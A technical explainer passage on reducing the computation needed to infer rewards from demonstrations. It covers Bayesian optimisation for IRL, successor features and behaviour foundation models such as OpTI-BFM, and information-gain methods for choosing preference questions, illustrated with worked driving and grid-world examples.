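Potential shaping with a potential h adds terms along a trajectory that cancel in pairs, leaving γᴸh(last state) − h(first state). All the trajectories share the first state, so h(first state) drops out of ρ. The last-state term also drops out if the trajectories end in the same state, and otherwise shrinks as they get longer. Doubling the reward, by contrast, changes the predicted choices and lowers ρ at the fork to 0.165.

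BO-IRL calculates ρ for several demonstrations, ten in the gridworld, and applies the RBF kernel to the resulting list of numbers. Rewards that differ only by a constant produce the same list, so testing one gives the score for all of them. Two rewards can also produce the same list because they agree on every sampled trajectory, yet imply different behaviour on routes outside the sample, so the number of random trajectories matters. Balakrishnan and colleagues used five per demonstration in the gridworld and 2,000 on a road network.

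### How many tests it saved

The main experiments measured how many tests each method needed before its best reward produced a policy that matched the expert's total under the true reward. The road network is that of Börlange, Sweden, with 20,199 states and simulated drivers. In the maze, a ball has to reach a target whose position is unknown. The searches started from badly fitting candidates to make the task harder. Each cell gives the share of runs that succeeded, then the mean number of tests and its spread.

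| Method | Gridworld | Road network | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| BO-IRL with the projection | 70%, 16.0 ± 15.6 | 100%, 2.0 ± 1.1 | 80%, 51.4 ± 23.1 |
| BO-IRL with the RBF kernel | 50%, 30.0 ± 34.4 | 80%, 9.5 ± 6.3 | 20%, 28 ± 4 |
| BO-IRL with the Matérn kernel | 60%, 22.2 ± 12.2 | 100%, 5.6 ± 3.8 | 20%, 56 ± 29 |
| Bayesian IRL | 80%, 630.5 ± 736.9 | 80%, 98 ± 167.4 | not run |
| AIRL | 70%, 70.4 ± 23.1 | 100%, 80 ± 36.3 | 80%, 90.0 ± 70.4 |

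If each test took an hour, 630 tests would take 26 days and 16 would take 16 hours. Most of this saving comes from Bayesian optimisation itself, which needed only 22 tests in the gridworld and 6 on the road network with a standard Matérn kernel and no projection. The projection reduced both numbers, but it helped most in the maze, where it raised the success rate from 20% to 80%.

The exact ratios are less reliable than the general pattern. In the gridworld, the spread is about as large as the mean for both BO-IRL and Bayesian IRL. The means presumably leave out failed runs, which have no count because they never reached the target. All the success rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per method, in which case 70% and 80% differ by a single run. BO-IRL also tests a few initial candidates outside its budget. If the counts exclude these, the initial tests could make up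 most of the work on the road network.

The work per test also differs between the methods. PolicyWalk, the Bayesian sampler, usually starts planning from a nearby policy, and it estimates a whole posterior. An AIRL iteration is a short update without a complete planning run, so AIRL may take less time overall even though it runs more tests.

In the gridworld and on the road network, Bayesian IRL's samples stayed close to the true reward, while BO-IRL found several separate regions of the reward space that explained the demonstrations equally well. On the road network, any reward with the right balance between travel time and left turns explained them well. On 54 real trips from Börlange, where the true reward is unknown, BO-IRL reached a good fit within a few tests, though the projection did slightly worse than the standard kernels.

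### Better fits, worse policies

Some of the rewards BO-IRL found fitted the demonstrations better than the expert's own reward did. The Fetch-Reach experiment, in which a simulated robot arm has to move its gripper to a randomly placed target, showed why this is a problem. The reward's two parameters are a distance threshold and a penalty that applies whenever the gripper is farther than that from the target. To test a candidate, Balakrishnan and colleagues trained three policies with reinforcement learning and averaged the resulting likelihoods.

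After 11 tests, the best candidate had a small threshold, so the gripper had to get close to the target. After 90 tests, the search had found a candidate with a better score and a much larger threshold. Under this reward, every position inside a wide sphere around the target is equally good, so the robot gets no extra reward for finishing the movement. The success rate rose early in the search and then fell, even though the fit kept improving. The projection still gave higher success rates than the standard kernels.

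The maze showed the same pattern. By the fourth test, the best-fitting reward placed the target close to its true position. Between tests 9 and 20, the search moved on to rewards that fitted better but placed the target farther away, and the policies didn't improve.

A more efficient search can't fix this and may reach the misleading fits sooner. Balakrishnan and colleagues warn against "blindly" minimising the score and suggest analysing the solutions before choosing one. This takes little extra computation, because the search has already trained a policy for every candidate it tested. A researcher can keep all the candidates that score close to the best and watch how their policies behave. In Fetch-Reach, that would mean comparing the candidates from tests 11 and 90 instead of automatically keeping the one from test 90.

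### How many parameters it can handle

All these experiments inferred two or three parameters. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) applied Bayesian optimisation to IRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, three years before Balakrishnan and colleagues, who thought they were the first to do so. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski wanted to infer rewards from summaries of behaviour, such as how long a commute took, without seeing the route. They used 200 tests for a reward with two parameters and 600 for one with three. This was more than BO-IRL used, because they aimed to map the whole likelihood, not just find its peak.

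Frazier puts the usual limit for Bayesian optimisation at about 20 parameters. The method struggles beyond that because distances between candidates grow with the number of parameters. If each parameter ranges from 0 to 1, the squared distance between two random candidates averages D/6 for D parameters. With ℓ = 0.5, the RBF correlation at that distance is 0.37 for three parameters and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for 60. With 60 parameters, testing one candidate therefore gives almost no information about the rest of the space.

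Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, found a simple remedy in assuming longer lengthscales when there are more parameters. If ℓ grows with the square root of D, the correlation in this example stays at 0.37 however many parameters there are. The drawback is having to assume that the score changes more gradually as each parameter varies. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, trace many earlier failures to the starting values used to fit the Gaussian process, which can make the gradients too small for the fitting to progress.

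*BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) compared the simple remedy with more elaborate methods on six problems that had between 60 and 6,392 parameters, and found no convincing evidence that a more complex model does better. But most methods had 1,000 tests per run, which would take about six weeks at an hour per test, and none of the problems involved inferring a reward. In ordinary optimisation, any point that beats the alternatives is useful, but reward inference also needs to find the other regions that fit equally well. In thousands of dimensions, 1,000 tests can't come close to covering those regions.

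Another way around the limit is to have a language model choose the form of the reward, leaving only a few numbers for Bayesian optimisation to set. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Pixels*, using five demonstrations per task. The language model writes a short program that measures progress on the task, and Bayesian optimisation sets the program's thresholds and weights. The score is based on criteria such as whether progress rises steadily during the demonstrations, so a test requires no policy training. With the resulting rewards, a real robot arm learned to open a box and insert a peg within 20 minutes, succeeding in all 20 trials of each task. By then, the best competing method had succeeded in 8 trials of opening the box and 5 of inserting the peg.

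The program serves as a potential for reward shaping, so it helps the robot learn a goal defined by a separate success signal. It doesn't test any hypothesis about what the person wants, so the approach addresses the testing problem less than it appears to.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, divide the work in a similar way but train a policy for each set of weights. On nine simulated robotics tasks, their method needed an average of 40 training runs, against 69 for Eureka, in which the language model also picks the weights. They also scored rewards by success at a known task. To score rewards against demonstrations instead, they would have to assume that the language model had included everything the person cares about.

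### Parallel, cheaper and comparative tests

Batch versions of Bayesian optimisation pick several candidates at once so that several machines can test them in parallel, and they discourage picks that are too close together. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used batches of 50 to infer three parameters of a model of how people search a computer menu, such as how long each glance lasts. Their data included only how long each search took and whether the item was in the menu. They ran 1,000 tests in 20 rounds. If each test took an hour, this would take 20 hours on 50 machines, compared with about six weeks on one. However, each candidate is chosen with somewhat less information, because the results for the others in its batch are not yet known.

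Multi-fidelity methods mix full tests with faster, less accurate ones, which for rewards might use a short planning horizon or stop training early. These quick tests can be wrong in a consistent direction, as when a one-stretch horizon at the fork made the hurry reward look better than the scenery reward. *On Some Tunable Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization Frameworks* (2025) compared several such methods on standard test functions. One of them repeatedly got stuck in a local optimum, partly because it used too few accurate tests. No version for inferring rewards seems to have been published yet, so anyone trying one should save some full tests for the end.

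Bayesian optimisation can also work from comparisons, where a person says which of two options is better instead of giving a score. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, prove that the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option grows no faster than the number of scores needed. Finding the option a person likes best doesn't necessarily reveal why they like it, though Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, also infer a Gaussian process reward from the answers. They have so far done this only with simulated users.

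### When to use it

Bayesian optimisation suits rewards with a few parameters and tests that take minutes or longer. Fitting a Gaussian process to N tests takes on the order of N³ operations. For 1,000 tests that is 10⁹ operations, about as many as 90 runs of value iteration in the 144-state grid world. Running value iteration on more candidates would be quicker there than choosing candidates carefully. When each test takes an hour of deep reinforcement learning, the time spent on the Gaussian process is negligible.

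Gradient methods are better for rewards with many parameters. Each planning run gives Bayesian optimisation a single score, whereas the maximum-entropy method also gets the direction in which to adjust every parameter, whether there are five or 144,000. But a gradient search returns only one answer, which may be a local optimum. It also needs a score that changes smoothly, and the score may not do so when the reward itself jumps at a threshold, as in Fetch-Reach. Bayesian optimisation is the safer choice if several quite different rewards might explain the data, or if the simulator provides no gradients.

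Some problems have enough structure to avoid nested loops altogether, so this is worth checking first. In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2025) merged the two loops into one optimisation problem for a class of models of human movement. On a simulated reaching task, this gave equivalent results 15 times faster.

Sampling is the natural choice when planning takes little computation and the goal is a posterior. The bell curves in BO-IRL describe uncertainty about the score an untested reward would get, not about which reward the person has. Even when a reward's score is known precisely, many other rewards may fit equally well. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski obtained a posterior by using the fitted Gaussian process as a stand-in for the likelihood, combining it with a prior and sampling from the result, which requires no further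 planning. The posterior is only as accurate as the Gaussian process, so before relying on it, a researcher should test a few more rewards in regions where the posterior probability is high but the search has tested little.

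## Paying for planning once, with successor features and pretrained policies

Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of planning runs by choosing candidates carefully. If thousands of candidates need testing anyway, or if many people act in the same environment, it may take less computation to do the planning in advance. This approach, called amortisation, does one large computation first so that each later test takes little computation. It is possible because the candidates differ only in their rewards. For example, how often a given way of behaving leads to the park doesn't depend on whether the person likes parks.

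### Successor features

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), and consider one fixed policy π. If φₜ is the list of features t steps from now, the policy's Q-values are

Q^π(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ w · φₜ] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φₜ] = w · ψ^π(s, a)

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be factored out of the sum. This leaves the successor features ψ^π(s, a), a list of the expected discounted sum of each feature if the person takes action a in state s and then follows π. Peter Dayan introduced the idea for tables of states in 1993, and André Barreto and colleagues extended it to features in 2017. The feature totals in the economists' choice-probability estimator are the successor features of the behaviour in the data.

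Take again the person who is either at home or in the park and can stay or walk to the other place, with γ = 0.9. One feature is 1 for each step spent staying in the park, and the other is 1 for each step spent staying at home. The policy is to go to the park and remain there. Walking to the park from home gives 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted park steps, so the successor features are (9, 0). Staying at home for one step first gives (8.1, 1). Scoring this policy under any candidate now takes two multiplications and an addition per action:

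| Candidate | Weights (park, home) | Stay home, this policy | Walk, this policy | Stay home, best policy | Walk, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the park | (1, 0) | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Likes both | (1, 1) | 9.1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Likes home | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8.1 |

The last two columns show the Q-values that the Boltzmann formula needs, and only the first candidate's match the fixed policy's scores. A person who likes home would not go to the park and stay there, so that policy's scores are a poor guide to what they would do. With α = 1, the scores imply a 0.73 probability that this person stays home, when the correct figure is 0.87. If an observer saw the person stay home ten times, the candidate's likelihood would be nearly six times too low. Successor features make it possible to evaluate a policy with little computation, but they don't find the best one.

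### A policy for every set of weights

Storing more policies closes the gap. Suppose the program also stores the successor features of a policy that goes home and stays there. These are (0, 10) for staying home and (0, 8.1) for walking to the park. If the program scores both policies under each candidate and takes the higher score for each action, it gets the correct Q-values for all three candidates.

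Larger problems need far more than two policies, so researchers train a neural network that takes the reward weights as an input. For any weights w it gives successor features ψ(s, a, w) and a policy

π_w(s) = the action a that maximises w · ψ(s, a, w)

Training draws many weights and improves the policy for each, so that π_w ends up close to optimal for the reward w · φ. To test a candidate, a program feeds the candidate's weights to the network, computes w · ψ(s, a, w) for each available action and puts the results into the Boltzmann formula. The test needs no value iteration sweeps or reinforcement learning. However, it doesn't correct the network's errors if the network is wrong about some region of weights, whereas value iteration gets closer to the right answer with every sweep.

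### Starting from past experience

*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) introduces BASIS, an IRL method that also learns the features. An agent first does ordinary reinforcement learning on several tasks in one environment. It learns a feature network φ and a successor-feature network ψ, both shared by all tasks, and a separate list of weights w for each task. Training pushes w · φ towards the rewards the agent receives and ψ towards the discounted sum of φ.

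Given demonstrations of a new task, BASIS starts from the average of the old weights. It then adjusts the weights and the successor features ψ together to make the demonstrated actions probable under the Boltzmann formula while keeping ψ consistent with φ. Adjusting ψ matters because the demonstrator may follow a policy that was not optimal for any earlier task.

In a fruit-picking grid world, each pretraining task rewarded one kind of fruit, while the demonstrator wanted mostly red fruit and some orange. After 100 demonstrations, BASIS predicted the true rewards more accurately than the other methods did after 1,000. On a simulated motorway, BASIS kept to the demonstrator's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn. Across the fruit world and two driving simulators, BASIS surpassed the other methods' final results with less than a third of the demonstrations.

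These comparisons measure the number of demonstrations rather than computing time, so they show a saving in human effort. In the fruit world, the policy still scored about 15 points below the expert's 40 after 10,000 demonstrations, so its behaviour was less impressive than the relative results suggest. Someone also has to design pretraining tasks that resemble what the demonstrator might want. If no task involves scenery, nothing trains the feature network to represent it.

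Meta-learned IRL also uses past experience, but it trains on earlier IRL problems, each with its own demonstrations, so that it needs only a few demonstrations for the next one. Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka (2018), Kelvin Xu and colleagues (2019) and Lantao Yu and colleagues (2019) developed versions of it. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that demonstrations are hard to collect, while reinforcement learning needs only a simulator. They judged most existing meta-learning methods to be limited to small problems, so they built their own baseline by pretraining their network on IRL problems. It did worse than BASIS, but this is only one comparison, and with a baseline they designed themselves.

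### Dropping the adversarial game

Successor features also simplify adversarial IRL, whose outer loop looks for the reward under which the expert most outscores the learner. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, use the fact that for linear rewards with weights of limited size, the answer is a formula:

w ∝ ψ(expert) − ψ(learner)

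At the fork, one feature counts steps on the short road and the other counts scenic stretches. Always taking the short road gives successor features of (0.9, 0), and always taking the scenic one gives (0, 1.71). Our driver, who took the scenic road on two mornings of three, averages (0.3, 1.14). If the learner always takes the short road, subtracting its features from the driver's gives (−0.6, 1.14), so the reward penalises the short road and favours the scenic one. The learner then takes the scenic road more often, until it does so two times in three and the difference is zero.

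The outer loop is then unnecessary, and the whole procedure becomes a single reinforcement learning run. The successor features also supply the Q-values for that run. If the features depend only on states, the method doesn't need the expert's actions, so it can learn from a video. Given one demonstration on each of ten simulated control tasks, it scored 16% higher on average than competing methods.

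It has two drawbacks for testing value hypotheses, though. As with GAIL, no useful reward remains once the learner matches the expert. Each new expert also needs a new training run, so no computation is reused.

### Forward-backward representations

All of this assumes that someone has chosen or learned good features. Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed in 2021 to derive them from the environment. They started with the successor measure M^π(s, a, s′), the discounted time policy π spends in each future state s′ after taking action a in state s. Multiplying each state's reward by this measure and summing the results gives the policy's Q-value for any reward. However, for 144 states and four actions, a single policy's successor measure has 82,944 entries, and every candidate reward may need a different policy.

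The forward-backward representation compresses this into two networks:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, w) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is how common the state is in the training data. The forward network F describes where the policy π_w leads, and the backward network B describes how to get to a state. Both typically output a list of about 50 numbers. Training uses recorded transitions without any rewards. To handle a new reward r, a program averages r(s)B(s) over a sample of states. The result is w, and the Q-values are F(s, a, w) · w. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the compression were exact, π_w would be optimal for every possible reward. F turns out to be the successor features of a rescaled version of B, so this is the policy family described above with learned features.

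Models pretrained like this are called behaviour foundation models. Most of them control simulated bodies. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, for instance, trained Meta Motivo to move a humanoid, and it performed competitively with methods trained for a specific task.

In *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) used forward-backward models to imitate an expert from a single demonstration. Their fastest method rewards each state in proportion to how often the expert visited it, so the weights are the average of B over the demonstration. This took under five seconds and earned 69% of the expert's return, while a method that trained a policy on a similar reward earned 70% in about seven hours. But a reward based on visits doesn't show why the expert went somewhere, so it would imply that our driver likes any road they had to use.

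Another of their methods comes much closer to testing value hypotheses. It searches for the weights w under which the policy π_w gives the demonstrated actions the highest probability. Since each π_w is near-optimal for some reward, this is a maximum-likelihood search over candidate rewards in which a pass through a network replaces the inner loop. The search took about a minute and earned 68% of the expert's return. Ordinary behavioural cloning, which considers all policies, took more than three hours and earned 31%. Restricting the search to policies that are near-optimal for some reward evidently helps when there is only one demonstration.

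### OpTI-BFM: inferring the weights while acting

Averaging r(s)B(s) requires the reward of every state in the sample, usually 50,000 of them. That is easy if code computes the reward, but not if a person has to judge each state. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, reduce the number of reward labels needed by letting the learner choose where to collect them. Their method, OpTI-BFM, starts with a pretrained family of policies and no information about the reward. At each step it takes an action and observes a reward.

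Because the reward is assumed to be w · φ(s), possibly with noise, the learner can estimate the weights by least squares:

ŵ = V⁻¹ Σ φ(sᵢ) rᵢ, where V = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ) φ(sᵢ)ᵀ

The small term λI keeps V invertible before there is enough data. V also measures how well the learner has explored each combination of features. The weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid around the estimate,

(w − ŵ)ᵀ V (w − ŵ) ≤ β²

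which is narrow in directions the learner has seen a lot of and wide in the others. The number β sets how cautious to be about ruling weights out. The learner then follows the policy with the highest value under the most favourable plausible weights. For a policy with successor features ψ, that value is

ψ · ŵ + β √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

The first term is the policy's estimated value, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. OpTI-BFM draws 128 sets of weights from the ellipsoid, computes the sum of the two terms for each set's policy, and picks the policy with the highest sum.

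Suppose λ = β = 1, the true reward is the hurry reward, and the learner has driven the short road once, receiving −1. The estimate is (−0.5, 0) and the diagonal of V is (2, 1). The short road's optimistic value is −0.45 + 0.64 = 0.19, and the scenic road's is 0 + 1.71 = 1.71. On the second morning, the learner therefore takes the scenic road at the fork and receives −1 on each stretch. The estimated scenic weight is now −0.67, and the scenic road's optimistic value falls to −1.14 + 0.99 = −0.15. On the third morning, the learner returns to the short road after only three reward labels.

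#### The guarantee

Regret is the total reward lost by not knowing the true weights from the start. Rupf and colleagues prove that after n episodes with d features, the expected regret grows no faster than d√n, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, so the average loss per episode shrinks at least as fast as d/√n, up to the same factors.

The proof covers a version that changes its weights only at the start of each episode. It also assumes that the successor features are exact, that the reward is linear in the features, and that the learner maximizes the optimistic value exactly. Without exact successor features and linear rewards, the bound gains terms that grow at least in proportion to n, so it no longer guarantees that the average loss will go to zero.

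#### The results

The experiments used four tasks for each of three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, OpTI-BFM matched the policy inferred from 50,000 labelled states. A method from *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) made slower progress from the same uninformed start. It searches for good weights by trial and error and ignores the linear structure. Updating OpTI-BFM's weights at every step also worked better than updating them once per episode, which is the version the proof covers.

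Five thousand labels are still a lot for a person to provide. In a variant, the learner requests a label only if the answer would shrink the ellipsoid by more than a set amount, which is a simple measure of information gain. On the easier tasks, this variant performed as well with less than a tenth as many labels, but it needed more episodes. All the labels came from programmed reward functions, and people may not be able to give consistent numerical scores to single moments of a robot's movement.

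OpTI-BFM adds little computation. A step took 3.6 milliseconds on one graphics card, compared with 0.8 for running a known policy. It also provides a posterior, the probabilities of the weights given the data. If the prior and noise follow bell curves, so does the posterior, which is centred on ŵ with a spread given by V⁻¹. A program can draw a reward from the posterior and immediately have a policy for it, and Rupf and colleagues tested a variant that acts this way. However, this posterior relies on observed rewards. With demonstrations alone, the Boltzmann likelihood doesn't give such a simple formula, so a program would have to sample weights and score each with the network.

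### Predicting the posterior directly

Another approach is to train a network to map demonstrations directly to a posterior over rewards. A program draws a reward from the prior, plans for it, simulates a person with that reward, and records the reward and the behaviour. It repeats this many times, then trains the network to predict the reward from the behaviour, scoring each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. This score is highest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the posterior.

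We can see why by simulating three mornings for each of 5,000 hurry drivers and 5,000 scenery drivers. About 340 of the hurry drivers and 1,570 of the scenery drivers will take the scenic road exactly twice. Of the drivers with that record, 82% have the scenery reward, which matches the posterior probability from Bayes' rule. The network learns such proportions without calculating a likelihood, and it can interpolate to records that never came up in the simulation.

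Each simulated person needs a planning run, so simulating 100,000 people takes about an hour in the 144-state grid world but years with deep reinforcement learning. This saves no computation for a single real person, because a program could use the same runs to score that person's behaviour directly. It saves computation when there are many people to interpret, or when a pretrained policy family can simulate people without planning. The network's accuracy also depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. If real people make mistakes that the simulated ones never make, the network may return a narrow posterior around the wrong reward. The technique is well established for scientific simulators, but there is little evidence of how well it works for inferring rewards.

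### Data coverage and changed environments

Successor features are only reliable for behaviour that the training data cover. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) pretrained forward-backward models on different amounts of data for a task in which a walker does flips. With 100,000 recorded transitions, the results were too erratic to tell good inference methods from bad ones. The results began to stabilise at 500,000 transitions, and by a million the differences between methods were clear.

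The kind of training data also matters. In *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024) compared models trained on recordings of undirected exploration with models trained on recordings of agents learning a few specific tasks. The latter were substantially better for all four simulated bodies, but the standard method still scored close to zero on a humanoid. It worked only after they changed the training to favour recorded actions with high estimated value, which keeps the policy from drifting towards actions the data don't cover. The same change made most results worse on the exploration data. They suggest training several variants and comparing them on a few validation tasks, which multiplies the computation needed for pretraining.

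Successor features also depend on the transitions. If a slip road lets our driver skip the first scenic stretch, the scenic road's successor feature drops from 1.71 to 0.9. The driver's weights haven't changed, but the stored numbers are now wrong, and so is every prediction about the scenic road. Agrawal and colleagues measured the effect of such changes by altering the physics after pretraining. Moderate extra friction in the cheetah's joints brought the standard imitation method's performance close to zero.

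Their remedy keeps the pretrained model unchanged but chooses the weights differently. The standard method picks the weights whose policy best imitates the expert on average over the demonstrated states. The robust version assumes that an adversary can make some of those states more common, within limits, and picks the weights that do best in the worst case. With the robust version, performance declined more slowly under nearly all the changes they tried. The strongest version took ten minutes per task, compared with one minute for the standard method.

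Using a pretrained behaviour model to generate the expert demonstrations favours these methods over those that train a policy from scratch, because such models can easily reproduce the experts' behaviour. Robust weights are also a poor guide to what a person wants, because they are chosen to hedge against changes in the environment rather than to explain the person's behaviour.

### Rewards outside the span of the features

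With d features, the rewards a model can represent exactly form a d-dimensional space, the span of the features. Least squares projects any other reward onto this space, replacing it with the closest weighted sum of the features. Suppose our driver doesn't mind the first scenic stretch (reward 0) but hates the second, which runs along a cliff (reward −2). A feature that counts scenic stretches has the same value for both, so each gets a reward of −1.

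The error is small at first. The scenic road is worth −1.71 under the projected reward and −1.62 under the true one, and the short road is better under both. With the slip road, which leads straight to the cliff, the true value of the scenic road is −1.8, but the projected reward gives −0.9. The model predicts that the driver is indifferent between the two roads, but the driver would actually avoid the cliff.

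Touati and Ollivier called this loss of detail reward blurring. Forward-backward training concentrates on the main patterns in how the environment evolves, so fine spatial detail tends to be lost first, which is a problem for tasks like moving a gripper to an exact point.

OpTI-BFM's posterior does not reveal the problem. V depends on which states the learner has visited and not on the rewards it received there, so the ellipsoid keeps shrinking even if no weights fit the rewards well. To keep the guarantee, Rupf and colleagues must widen the ellipsoid by an amount that grows with the number of steps and the size of the mismatch, which is unknown in practice. The residuals of the least-squares fit are therefore worth checking. If they are much larger than the expected label noise, the features probably omit something the reward depends on.

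Cetin and colleagues tried to remove the restriction by computing the weights in stages. The first few weights come from fixed features, as before, the next from features that depend on the first weights, and so on. If the early weights place the reward in the top-left corner of a room, the later features can describe that corner in detail. Cetin and colleagues proved that two stages are enough, in principle, to represent any mapping from rewards to weights.

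In practice, staged features improved the score by only about 15% when a simulated robot arm had to reach precise targets. They helped slightly on walking and running tasks and not at all on the humanoid. Changing how the policy was trained helped more, and more than doubled the score on the arm. With both changes, models pretrained without rewards scored a total of 719.5 points on nine standard locomotion datasets, while two leading methods that train on each task's reward scored 692.6 and 752.9. Cetin and colleagues conclude that the range of representable rewards was not the main limit on performance in these environments. Staged features would also complicate inference, because OpTI-BFM's least-squares formula relies on the features staying fixed.

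The span can also shrink during training. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) learned features by predicting the next state's features from the current ones. This is simpler than forward-backward training, but the features of different states grew more alike. If two of the 50 features become identical, the model can represent only a 49-dimensional space of rewards. A penalty that keeps the features uncorrelated prevented this, and the simple method then matched or beat more complicated methods. It also worked on datasets with poor coverage, where those methods did badly.

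One can also use the projected weights as a starting point and continue training on the task, as Sikchi and colleagues do. Jajoo and colleagues put the improvement at 10% to 40%. The extra training needs new experience for every task, which offsets some of the savings from pretraining.

### When pretraining pays

Pretraining saves time once the number of tests exceeds

pretraining time / (time for one planning run − time for one test with the pretrained model)

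Agrawal and colleagues' pretraining took about 14 hours on a single older graphics card. Imitating an expert then took one minute, while a robust method that trained a policy from scratch took 5 hours and 23 minutes. Pretraining therefore saves about 5.37 hours per expert, and saves time overall from the third expert onwards (14 / 5.37 = 2.6). If it takes four pretraining attempts to get a good model, it saves time overall from the eleventh.

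Whether pretraining saves time when testing candidate rewards depends almost entirely on how long one planning run takes. The table is based on an assumed 14 hours of pretraining and excludes the time for the tests.

| One planning run takes | Tests needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 38 milliseconds (144-state grid world) | 1.3 million |
| 1 minute | 840 |
| 1 hour | 14 |

In a small grid world, training a large network is rarely worthwhile, but storing the successor features of a few policies requires few resources. The saving is much larger in deep reinforcement learning. OpTI-BFM's timings, from a newer graphics card, imply about 0.02 milliseconds to score one candidate in one state. At that speed, scoring 10,000 candidates on four demonstrations of 1,000 steps each takes about 15 minutes instead of nearly 14 months. If the Boltzmann formula has to compare many actions in each state, scoring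 takes several times as long, but still only hours.

Collecting the data may take longer than the training. A robot making ten moves a second needs 28 hours to record a million transitions, and nearly 12 days to record the ten million that Rupf and colleagues used. Using existing recordings, if there are any, saves this time.

Because the network's Q-values are approximate, it makes sense to rank candidates with them and then check the top ones with full planning. Twenty checks at an hour each take less than a day. Checking only the top candidates would reveal any whose high score came from an error in the network, but it would miss good candidates that the network ranked too low, so a few of the checks should go to candidates further down the list.

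## Choosing which questions to ask people

When several value hypotheses fit the data equally well, distinguishing them requires more information from the person, not faster scoring. The person's time is often scarcer than computation. A well-chosen question can replace several random ones, but choosing it takes computation, sometimes enough to keep the person waiting.

### Information gain

The usual measure of a question's value is its information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward. Entropy expresses this uncertainty in bits:

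H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the pᵢ are the probabilities of the candidates. Four equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2 bits. Suppose a person always picks the route with the higher reward, and a question offers them routes A and B. If two candidates favour A and two favour B, either answer leaves two candidates and 1 bit of entropy, so the gain is 1 bit. If only one candidate favours A, the person picks A with probability ¼, which leaves no uncertainty, and B with probability ¾, which leaves three candidates and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The expected entropy left is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is only 0.81.

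The answer to a two-way choice gives at most 1 bit of information. Finding the right one of 10,000 equally likely hypotheses therefore takes more than 13 questions on average, however well a program chooses them.

Real answers are noisy. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use an equivalent formula that makes the effect of noise clear:

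gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | candidate)

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the candidates. A good question is therefore easy for the person to answer, but the program can't predict the answer. Suppose we ask our driver to choose between the short road and the scenic one when the hurry and scenery rewards are equally likely. The probability of choosing the short road is 0.83 under the hurry reward and 0.14 under the scenery reward. The average is 0.49, so the first term is almost exactly 1 bit. The second term is 0.62 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.38 bits.

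Calculating the gain takes no planning. A program samples rewards from the posterior, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to find the probability of each answer under each sample, and averages the results. With 1,000 samples and 500,000 possible questions, this takes half a billion small calculations. Finding the best sequence of questions is intractable in general, so programs work greedily, choosing the question with the largest immediate gain at each step.

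### Volume removal and disagreement

An older rule, volume removal, looks only at how evenly the program expects the answers to split. Each answer multiplies every candidate's probability by the likelihood of that answer, and the rule maximises the total probability this is expected to remove before rescaling. If p is the average predicted probability of the first of two answers, the score is

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

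which is highest at p = ½. When answers are exact, this works well. In the example with four candidates, the even split scores 0.5 and the uneven one 0.375, the same order as under information gain.

When answers are noisy, the rule can select useless questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible score. With K options, the score is 1 minus the sum of the squares of the K answer probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the sum of their squares is at least 1/K, so no question can score above 1 − 1/K. If the options are identical, each answer has probability 1/K under every candidate, which gives this maximum. At the fork, asking the driver to compare the short road with itself scores 0.5, slightly more than the 0.4997 for comparing the two roads. Either answer to the higher-scoring question halves every candidate's probability,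 so rescaling restores the original probabilities.

Neural network rewards have no simple posterior to sample from. A common substitute is an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same answers. If a fraction p of the networks predicts that the person will prefer the first option, the ensemble's disagreement is p(1 − p). This avoids identical options, because all the networks treat them alike, but it ignores how confident each network is. The table gives the scores for a set of ten networks:

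| Probability of the first answer | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for five networks, 0.01 for five | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 for nine networks, 0.01 for one | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.51 for five networks, 0.49 for five | 0.0003 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 for all (identical options) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

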